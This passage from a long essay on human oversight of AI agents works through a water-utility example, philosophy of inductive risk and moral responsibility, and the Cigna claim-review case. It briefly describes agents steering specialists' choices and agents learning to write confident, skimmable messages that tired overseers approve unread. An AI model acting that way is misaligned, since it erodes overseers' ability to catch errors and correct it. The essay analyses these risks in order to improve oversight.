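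The specialists may not have done anything wrong, since both options were defensible and it can be reasonable to accept someone else's good argument. The experiment cannot distinguish specialists whom the agent persuaded from those who simply went along. It shows how much an agent can decide when there is no wrong answer for an overseer to catch.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

The interface experiments lasted an hour or less, while an overseer may answer prompts for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" over time: people who constantly approve routine requests stop paying close attention, and because they do less of the underlying work, they lose the skill needed to notice a mistake.

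Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents on approvals could make this worse. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to write confident messages that are easy to skim, which would give later overseers even less to notice.

The cited evidence is narrower than the argument. It includes an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which raised concern that they lose skill after working with AI. Another study measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A third found that experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

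The colonoscopy study comes closest to measuring lost skill, but it was observational and can't rule out other changes in the doctors' work. The essay writers were producing text, not overseeing an agent. The developers' shortcuts show how people oversee agents now, but not that they used to do it better. None of this evidence measures whether approving an agent's actions for months makes someone worse at it. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often after many prompts, which fits the argument about fatigue but doesn't measure skill.

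Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person can evaluate search results after they appear, whereas an overseer has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These points show that adapting would be harder, but not that people won't manage it.

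A tired manager can recover overnight, but if she has let the agent plan the pumping for three years, she may no longer know how the hillside tank behaves on a hot evening. This loss of skill would most weaken an approval that rests on her understanding. A lead measurement from an independent laboratory would be as reliable as before, although she would still need some knowledge of the network to know which street to sample. Her trust in the agent would depend less on her own skill if someone else kept and audited its record.

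Companies could find out whether this is happening by planting known errors among the agent's requests and counting how many their overseers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of threats into X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues propose such tests for overseers but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff. If an overseer caught fewer errors by the end of each day but recovered by morning, fatigue would be the likely cause. If her results kept falling month after month, even after time off, she would probably be losing skill.

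## Value trade-offs that no check can settle

Even if every check the water company's manager could want confirms what the agent told her, she still has to decide whether the 8% saving justifies the extra days of low pressure. An accountant could confirm the saving, a laboratory could find little lead on the streets that matter, and an engineer could restore the old settings in under two hours. A second model of the hillside could give the same 1 in 50 chance of low pressure on a hot day.

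The district can expect four such days in ten summers instead of one. If the company spends $5 million a year on running costs, it would save $400,000 a year, or $4 million over the ten years. The saving is about $1.3 million for each extra day of low pressure. If the district has 2,000 homes, that is about $670 per home for each extra day.

These sums make the trade clearer, but two managers could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the trade is a good one. One might think that most households would accept a day of low water pressure for $670. The other might object that the households will not get the money, and that the loss is much worse for a dialysis patient than for a gardener.

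More facts would help only up to a point. A survey could show that 60% of the people on the hillside would accept the change in return for a discount, but not what the company owes the other 40%. Questions like this are about values, meaning how much different outcomes matter and what people owe each other. They come up more often with whole plans than with single commands, which may be another reason users of coding agents reject a higher share of plans.

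Lead seems easier because a legislature or regulator has already weighed people's health against the cost of protecting it and set a legal limit, so the manager only has to compare a measurement with that limit. In this example, nobody has set a limit for low pressure on the hillside.

### Whether facts come free of values

Separating facts from values is harder than this suggests, because someone has to decide when the evidence for a factual claim is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this decision depends on values. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists must judge how much is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers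 call this the problem of inductive risk.

Scientists also have biases and personal reasons for choosing their topics. A critic can reply that good scientists keep these out of their results, but even good scientists need a standard of evidence. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists were that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough.

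The agent's statement that lead "will stay under the legal limit" raises the same problem. If its simulations gave a 97% chance of this, the agent treated a 3% chance of too much lead as small enough to leave out. The statement would then include a judgment about how much risk the residents should bear, but the manager would read it as a fact.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor vaccinating a child needs to be surer of this than a vet vaccinating a pet monkey.

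Suppose the batch has a 99.9% chance of being clean, and give the benefit of a clean vaccination a value of 1 in both cases. If infecting the child would be 10,000 times as bad as the benefit is good, and infecting the monkey 100 times as bad, the expected values are:

child: 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ −9

monkey: 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 ≈ 0.9

The doctor should refuse the batch and the vet should use it, although both rely on the same probability. A scientist who simply accepted the hypothesis would mislead the doctor, and rejecting it would mislead the vet. Applying the strictest standard everywhere would be wrong for every less serious use.

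Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 99.9% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, which again requires judging how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admits that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that it does not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state laws without probabilities. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

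Jeffrey's proposal works better as a rule for agents than as a full account of science. An agent that reports a 1 in 50 chance has still decided how many simulations to run and how to round the result. But these decisions matter much less than leaving out a 3% chance of too much lead, and the manager can check whether they affect her choice by asking for a range, such as 1 in 60 to 1 in 40, and seeing whether she would choose the same schedule at both ends.

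### What the agent would have to report

Under Jeffrey's scheme, the agent would replace its assurances with estimates. With invented figures, they might look like this:

| Original message | Report under Jeffrey's scheme |
|---|---|
| Lead will stay under the legal limit | 0.2% chance that any home exceeds the limit this summer; if so, probably 10 to 40 homes for up to six weeks |
| The company can restore the old schedule within two hours | 95% chance within two hours, 99.9% within eight |
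| Running costs will fall by 8% | 90% chance of a saving between 6% and 9% |
| Chance of low pressure on a hot day rises to 1 in 50 | Between 1 in 40 and 1 in 60, affecting 2,000 homes for about three hours in the evening |

The manager needs the details about homes and hours because she can't judge how bad the outcome would be from a probability alone. The agent would also have to avoid or define words such as "safe" and "acceptable".

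Even then, the agent would have made one large value judgment by choosing this schedule out of thousands. If it looked for the cheapest schedule that met every legal limit, it gave no weight to low pressure that the law allows. To leave that judgment to the manager, it would have to show her what she could get instead. Suppose these were the best options:

| Schedule | Saving | Low-pressure days expected in ten summers |
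|---|---|---|
| Current | None | 1 |
| A | 5% | 1 |
| B | 7% | 2 |
| C (proposed) | 8% | 4 |

Compared with the current schedule, C saves about $1.3 million for each extra day of low pressure. But A achieves most of that saving without adding any low-pressure days. Choosing C over B saves another $500,000 over ten years and adds two days, which is only $250,000 per extra day, or $125 per home. A manager who would have approved C by itself might well prefer B after seeing this comparison.

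The agent could still recommend a schedule if it stated the value judgment behind its recommendation. For example, it could say that C is better than B only if avoiding a day of low pressure is worth less than $250,000. This is a reversal condition about values, and the manager can disagree with the value judgment without disputing any of the agent's facts.

### Better judgment or rightful authority

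There are two quite different reasons to think the manager should decide what a day of low pressure is worth.

If better judgment were the only reason to leave the decision to the manager, that reason would disappear once the agent became the better judge. She might have better judgment because she has met people who live on the hillside and knows what happened during the last shortage. But an agent that had read every complaint and every study of water shortages might weigh them more consistently than a tired manager with 30 minutes.

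She might instead have the authority to decide, which does not depend on being the best judge. A competent patient is entitled to refuse an operation even if his doctor is right that he will regret it. A retired engineer who understands the network better than the manager still has no right to break into the control room and install his own schedule.

If authority is what matters, the agent can give the manager any amount of advice, and she can follow it. But however well the agent performs, the value it assigns to a low-pressure day should take effect only if someone entitled to make that judgment adopts it.

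### Taking moral advice from an agent

Some philosophers think that people should work out moral questions for themselves, whoever has the authority to decide. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, points out that nobody objects if you take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. But it seems odd to take her word that eating meat is wrong without thinking about it further.

Hills explains this by arguing that acting well requires moral understanding, a grasp of why an action is right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and thought only the first deserved moral credit. Hills considers someone who gives correct change only because another person told him it was the right thing to do. He does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. The same would be true of a manager who approved the schedule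 only because the agent called it fair.

Hills does not object to moral advice that people assess critically, and she thinks that children, and adults with poor judgment, may do better by deferring. For everyone else, she thinks deference usually falls short of an ideal but is not always wrong.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that taking someone's word on a moral question is no worse than taking it on any other question. A couple might ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding, because they know their own interests could bias them. Someone who grew up with many siblings may notice unfairness that others miss, much as an experienced doctor sees more in an X-ray.

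Sliwa thinks that the examples that make moral deference look bad are troubling for other reasons. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. The example is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer. If saving the child earns him less moral credit than it should, the reason is his ignorance rather than the call.

Sliwa's view is more convincing in the manager's case, because the residents have much more reason to care whether the decision is fair than whether the manager deserves moral credit for it. If her bonus depends on cutting costs, advice from someone else could correct her bias.

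But Sliwa's argument does not support accepting the agent's verdict. She thinks people can't settle a controversial question by trusting one adviser, just as the owner of a disputed Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by picking one expert to believe. Whether small savings for many people justify a burden on a few is controversial. Sliwa also separates taking advice from letting someone else decide, as when a woman with no confidence leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. The manager takes advice if the agent points out that the hillside bears the risk and she considers how much that matters, but she leaves the decision to the agent if she approves whatever it ranks first.

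It is also hard to show that an agent gives good moral advice. Sliwa discusses the philosopher Sarah McGrath's objection that there is no independent way to check a moral adviser's past answers, and replies that people can't independently check their own moral judgment either. If both are right, it would be hard to prove that either the manager or the agent is the better judge of what a low-pressure day is worth, which is another reason to base the manager's role on authority.

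### How often people hand over value judgments

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for three ways an AI system could distort a person's decision. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. The AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above protecting the forest, against their own values. Or it might draft a public comment that misrepresents their view.

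To measure the risk to people's values, the researchers had a Claude model rate how far users delegated moral judgments to the AI. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Rating | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
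| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Together, these make up about 2% of conversations. In the 7,883 conversations that the model rated moderate or severe, users almost always asked for the moral verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer. Many questions were about partners, relatives and other people in their lives.

The ratings measure the potential for harm, not actual harm. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in this sample in which the AI had clearly distorted someone's values, but they could detect such distortion only if the user recognized it in the same conversation. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than average, so a developer who relied on user ratings could easily miss the problem.

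These were conversations with a chatbot, not approvals of an agent's actions, so the rates may not apply to overseers. Someone who asks "am I wrong" knows she is asking for a judgment, but a manager who approves a schedule because it saves 8% may not notice that it includes a value judgment. A study of people who delegate moral questions would probably not include her. Similarly, an agent's randomly assigned preferences shaped most of the causal inference specialists' choices between defensible options.

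### Predicting what a patient would choose

In medicine, some researchers have proposed tools that could let hospitals make certain decisions that depend on values without anyone deciding at the time. When patients cannot decide for themselves, a relative or friend usually acts as a surrogate and tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful.

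According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use surveys to link treatment preferences with characteristics such as age, education and religion, then estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that the predictor would not respect patients as individuals, because its predictions would not draw on their own reasons and values.

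In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a version that uses a language model trained on the patient's writings and other personal data. They cite other researchers' early prototype of a similar tool, which was up to 70.6% accurate, at least as good as typical estimates for human surrogates.

Suppose a later version were always right, and a hospital, without asking anyone, followed its prediction that an unconscious man would refuse a ventilator. Would this wrong him? A friend who knows you would lend him your car should still ask if you are in the next room. But if you were unconscious and he took it to drive you to the hospital, you would have little to complain about. Accurate predictions are a poor substitute for permission when the person can answer, but they may be the best substitute when the person can't.

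The man would therefore lose little if nobody decided at the time. Asking his wife would give him no more say if her guess were the same, and would leave him worse off if she guessed wrong. This counts against the idea that legitimate decisions always need someone to make them at the time.

But the predictor's designers would still have had to make value judgments. Suppose a patient's fear of needles would have made her refuse an injection she otherwise had every reason to want. The predictor could aim for the choice she would have made or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. They may be right, but no accuracy test could show this, because the designers must choose the aim before they can define accuracy. Earp and colleagues also want families and clinicians to remain responsible for the final decision.

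Surrogates seem to want that too. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors. But a major theme in the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how these decisions are made. That is hard to defend if a surrogate's authority comes from the patient, unless the patient wanted the surrogate to have this freedom.

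In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that a language model will give a plausible answer even if the patient never said anything relevant. She proposes instead an AI tool that finds the patient's own statements and shows them with their dates and context, so that family and clinicians can weigh them. The water company's agent could similarly show the manager what hillside residents wrote after the last shortage, instead of estimating how much they would mind another.

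An agent could also try to predict the manager's decision, but she is available to answer, and she may not have a view to predict. She has never had to say what a day of low pressure is worth, and visiting the hillside might change her answer. Routine approvals would be easy to predict, at least as measured by overall accuracy. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, so a program that always predicted "yes" would almost always be right, although it would miss every refusal.

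### When the residents have the better claim

The company can put the manager in charge of its pumps, but the hillside residents never chose her to decide how much inconvenience they should accept for other people's benefit. If she lives elsewhere and her bonus depends on keeping costs down, she has a weaker claim to make this judgment than they do.

The company could ask the residents, but it would first have to decide which ones. Customers who stood to save money could easily outvote the hillside residents if everyone voted. If the vote were limited to hillside residents, they could block savings for everyone else to avoid a minor inconvenience. Sharing the savings with them would make the trade fairer, although a dialysis patient might need a backup water supply more than a discount.

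The company could ask the residents rather than simulate their answers, since the residents, unlike an unconscious patient, can speak for themselves. Earp and colleagues describe a study of such a simulation, in which language models used interviews with 1,052 people to predict their survey answers. The models matched those answers about 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

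A regulator or an elected council could also set a limit in advance, for example that no district should expect more than two low-pressure days in ten summers. Schedule C would then fail and B would pass, and the manager would only have to check a number, as she does with lead. Until someone sets such a limit or asks the residents, she could approve schedule A, which saves 5% and leaves the hillside no worse off, if the other checks supported it.

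## Moral responsibility for approving what one cannot understand

Suppose the water company's manager approves the new dosing schedule, and two months later a routine test finds too much lead in the water on one street. The residents will want to know who is to blame. The manager approved the schedule, but she didn't know it would raise lead levels and could not have worked that out herself.

### Control and knowledge

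Philosophers usually hold that someone can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and were aware enough of what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the awareness condition with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

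John would apparently be to blame only if he were aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what its consequences could be and what else he could do. The manager was unaware only of the consequence. She knew that she was changing the chemistry of the water, that lead harms people and that she could refuse.

Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a consequence to be responsible for it. Some think John is responsible for Mary's broken arm only if he believed she might break it, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. This matters a lot for overseers, who seldom foresee the particular harm but often know that something could go wrong.

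People don't have to be certain that they are doing harm to be blamed for it, either. In an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, a man called Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman believes it is arsenic but has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he doesn't know that he is poisoning her. He is no less to blame. An overseer who believes that an action will do harm and approves it anyway can't excuse herself by saying she had no proof.

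The manager's control was also limited because, although she could stop any schedule the agent proposed, she couldn't tell which ones were harmful.

### Culpable ignorance

John's excuse is much weaker if the gym gave him an operating manual when it hired him and he threw it away unread. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person unable to see later that what they are doing is wrong. Her 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance* describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He would have known of the danger if he had kept up with his medical journals.

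Approvers have many chances to do something similar. An overseer might hide the agent's log because it is distracting, or write a rule that allows every command beginning with "python". The manager might have decided not to order a water test.

Most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse people who are at fault for being ignorant, but Smith and others question this. One could blame the doctor only for neglecting his journals, not for the harm to the baby's eyes. Two managers who skipped the same water test would then be equally to blame, even if only one had the unusual pipes in her network. That seems fair to the managers, though the residents who drank the lead have a complaint that the other manager's residents don't.

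### Whether blame must trace back to a knowing wrong

Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that it is much harder to justify blaming people for what they did in ignorance than most of us assume. In outline:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance is their own fault.
2. People can't choose their beliefs directly, so ignorance is their fault only if it came from an earlier act for which they are to blame.
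3. They are to blame for the earlier act only if they knew it was wrong, or if their ignorance of that was also their own fault.
4. The chain must therefore end in an act that the person did while believing that it was wrong, all things considered.

An act is akratic when a person does it against their own better judgment. Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act".

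The manager didn't order a test because she didn't know that one street has unusual pipes. Suppose she would have learned this at a briefing three years ago, but she skipped it because the invitation made it sound like a talk about billing. If she didn't knowingly do wrong at any point, Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse her. They would also excuse most other people who do wrong, since few of them are conscious of doing wrong at the time.

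Most philosophers reject this conclusion, but they disagree about which step fails. William FitzPatrick denies that the chain has to end in a wrong done knowingly. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are acceptable. FitzPatrick blames him because he could have learned better and failed to do so out of vices such as arrogance or laziness. Neil Levy objects that Potter does not see these as vices, so as far as he can tell, he has no reason to change.

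On another view, which Wieland (2020) calls attributionism in *Ethics of ignorance*, people are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. This makes the manager blameworthy if she would have asked about the pipes had her own family lived on the street.

Alexander Guerrero's reply is the most useful for overseers. He argues that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if she is not at fault for being unsure. Overseers are often unsure in this way. Someone who allows "python3 setup.py" without opening the script knows she hasn't checked it, so she is aware of the risk when she clicks. She can therefore be to blame even if she did nothing earlier that she knew was wrong.

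Almost everything carries some risk, though, and passengers do nothing wrong by boarding a plane without inspecting the engines. An overseer seems to be at fault only if the risk is serious, she has a way to reduce it, and other people are counting on her to do so.

### When accepting the role is the wrong

If the manager had only half an hour, knew no chemistry and had nobody to ask, she may have had no way to reduce the risk. Her mistake may then have been agreeing to approve dosing schedules in the first place. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control at the moment of the crash, but people blame him for setting off tired.

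She is wrong to accept the role if she knows or suspects that she can't tell a bad schedule from a good one and others will treat her approval as a safeguard. The residents could then be worse off than if the company had no approver, because without one it might have paid for a water test. She may be justified in keeping the job if somebody less careful would replace her, but she could still tell the company that she may not be able to judge the schedules.

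People often take on such a role gradually. The manager may have agreed to review one schedule a month, with an engineer to advise her, and found two years later that she was reviewing five a day alone. She is then at fault, if at all, for not speaking up, and how much depends partly on what would have happened to her if she had. An employee who would have lost her job for speaking up has a better excuse than an executive who could have hired a chemist.

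### Cigna's medical directors

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna may have been in a similar position. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a Cigna process called PxDx. Software compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of conditions for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. According to former employees, these doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

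According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, or an hour per working day, but about 2,000 hours at one minute per claim, which is roughly a full working year. So if the count is right, this doctor cannot have averaged even a minute per claim, even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong.

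The published figures don't show how often the doctors overruled the software, so we can't calculate content-sensitivity from them. At least one denial was a mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that found a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it, calling it "not medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer sided with him and Cigna paid. The company had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

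Cigna called the story "riddled with factual errors". It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. It also says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines, and that medical directors review the ones where the codes don't match. The 94% figure doesn't answer the criticism, which concerns the other 6%. Cigna adds that the process matches codes without algorithms or AI. This makes little difference to whether the doctors were to blame, since they could sign without looking no matter what kind of program produced the list.

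Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that its plans promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they used the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

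Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed the other claims of three of the six patients, who did not rebut Cigna's evidence that their bills never went through PxDx. He let the rest of the case continue.

At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. The two sides proposed a timetable in which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would continue into December 2026, though the court then issued its own *Scheduling Order* (2025).

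If the former employees are right, the doctors can't plead ignorance as John can, because they knew they hadn't checked whether a particular patient needed the test. They could probably have understood any one of these claims in a few minutes, whereas the manager couldn't have understood her simulation in a month. The doctors lacked time, and Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared cases.

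Their best defense is that they trusted the list. If Cigna's policy is right about when a vitamin D test is useful, a doctor who opened every file might correct few mistakes at great expense. That could justify letting software deny the claims, but not putting a doctor's signature on the letter, because patients will take the signature to mean that a doctor considered their case.

Some of the blame may lie higher up. A former official who helped conceive the program said, "We thought it might fall into a legal gray zone", but added that the company's lawyers then approved it. Rosen might excuse the executives if the lawyers convinced them that they were doing nothing wrong. Guerrero would probably ask whether they still had doubts, and a legal opinion would not have settled whether the process was fair to patients.

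### Choosing not to know

Cigna arranged the work so that its doctors knew little about each patient, but people sometimes choose not to know. In the main experiment of Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), online participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI system put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see these risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them when they had the option.

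Those two figures are weak evidence of deliberate ignorance, because people may skip an explanation to save time. The effect of bonuses is better evidence. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1 if the borrower repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that the second group was more likely to look at the scores, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

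This difference almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. Participants with a stake in repayment therefore seem to have avoided learning that the AI penalized women or non-white borrowers, because knowing this would have made it harder to follow its advice and collect the bonus. Explanations that revealed this made participants 7.4 points more likely to move toward an equal allocation.

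The 8.8-point effect is modest, and most of those who skipped the explanation would probably have done so without the larger bonus. Some may not have seen how the explanation could be useful. In a second experiment, participants considered a borrower whom the AI had rated high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made an explanation more valuable, because participants could use it to check whether the AI had counted a harmless gap against the borrower. But they offered 25.6% less for it than before. Their offers rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

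Participants who judged other people's decisions did not excuse chosen ignorance. They could penalize loan officers who had a stake in repayment and followed a biased recommendation, and their penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the score.

An overseer who never opens the details of a request could be avoiding bad news, or she could just be busy. One test is whether she would have opened them if she had nothing to lose by refusing. If the manager's bonus depends on the 8% saving, she has the same motive as Chan's loan officers to leave the simulation of lead unread.

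### When nobody seems to be at fault

Suppose instead that everyone was careful. The manager had the water tested, engineers validated the simulation and the developer tested the agent, but the agent found a dosing pattern that affected old pipes in a way nobody could have predicted. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame for what they do. Normally the manufacturer answers for how it built a machine and the operator for how she used it. But neither can predict the behavior of a machine that keeps learning, so neither has enough control over it to deserve the blame.

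The main objection is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. The owner of a dog that bites can't excuse herself by saying she didn't foresee whom it would bite. Similarly, if the water company knew its agent might do harm in unforeseeable ways, it may have foreseen enough to be responsible for that harm. The objection doesn't cover a company that took a reasonable risk with proper precautions. But in that case perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with many accidents, and there is no gap in responsibility to fill.

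Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it. An overseer could easily end up in this position, because the record of an approval has their name on it and probably not the name of whoever decided how many requests they would get.

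However, the nearest human is sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. The case looks like a crumple zone, and Elish's idea is a useful warning, but showing that the driver took too much of the blame requires a separate account of how much she deserved.

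Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer part of such an account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control:

- tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it;
- tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

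The water agent would fail the first condition if it kept lead low only at the taps the company samples. It would fail the second if the manager was the only person answerable for the dosing and had no way to learn what it does. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action.

The difficulty is deciding which reasons and people are relevant. PxDx seems to have responded very well to the reasons of its designers, who wanted a cheap way to deny certain claims. Whether it met the tracking condition depends on whether the patients' reasons also count, which the condition doesn't specify. A company could also try to satisfy the tracing condition by sending a junior employee on a course about the agent and telling her that she is now responsible for it, which would make her an official crumple zone.

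People might also close the gap by agreeing to take responsibility. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The obvious objection is that volunteering for blame does not make a person deserve it. Maximilian Kiener's *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) defends a milder version, in which people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes. They would owe the victims a response, such as an explanation or an apology, even though they were not at fault.

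Kiener's version avoids that objection but is open to another. An employer can write the promise into a job description, and an employee who needs the job will sign it. She would then have to answer for harm she could not prevent or repair. The promise would mean more if it came from the water company, which keeps the savings and can pay for new pipes.

### How blame depends on the basis of approval

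The manager's share of the blame for the lead depends on the basis for her approval. If she understood that the new dosing could loosen lead on that street and approved it anyway, she meets the knowledge condition and is plainly to blame. If she only thought she understood, her blame depends partly on whether she tested her understanding, for instance by predicting what the simulation would show. Understanding a plan can therefore expose an overseer to more blame, which may tempt her to learn less about it.

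If she trusted the agent, her responsibility depends on whether she had good reason to. If it had a long record of dosing schedules that laboratories had checked, she did little wrong, and the blame might belong to a developer who hid earlier failures or replaced the model without telling her. If the agent's record covered only pumping, she would have been wrong to rely on it for lead even if the water had stayed clean.

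If the approver relied on a laboratory test, she isn't to blame for a mistake inside the laboratory, but she may still be to blame for what it tested. If she let the agent choose which streets to sample, a clean result gave her little reason to approve. Test records make it fairly easy to find out afterwards who sampled which tap and when, whereas it is hard to reconstruct what someone understood or why she trusted an agent.

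The low pressure on the hillside is different because everything she believed about it may have been true. If she decided the saving was worth the extra days of low pressure, she can't blame the agent or the laboratory for that decision.

### What designers and employers owe

The people who design an approval step often meet the conditions for blame more fully than the overseer does. They have more control, because they decide how many requests she gets, what each one shows her and how long she has. They may also know more about how well the step works. A tired overseer may not notice that she has stopped reading, but her employer can see it in the logs. Anyone at Cigna who read that one doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months could have worked out that nobody was studying them. Directors can be morally to blame for careless oversight even though courts rarely make them pay for it.

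Employers therefore owe overseers enough time, the facts that would change their answer, someone to ask and the freedom to refuse. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes an experiment in which managers gave lower bonuses to people who departed from AI advice, even when those people had worked harder and made better decisions. An overseer with a manager like that has an incentive to approve whatever the agent proposes.

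Chan's results suggest that designers shouldn't put unwelcome facts behind an optional button, especially if the overseer's pay depends on approving. The water company shouldn't tie the manager's bonus to savings from schedules she approves.

Companies also owe the people affected an honest account of what an approval involves. If nobody considers individual claims, an insurer should tell patients that software applied a rule, who adopted the rule, and how to challenge it. If tests show that overseers can't catch an agent's mistakes, the company should redesign the approval step or remove it. Otherwise the overseer takes the blame for those mistakes, and everyone else may think someone is checking.
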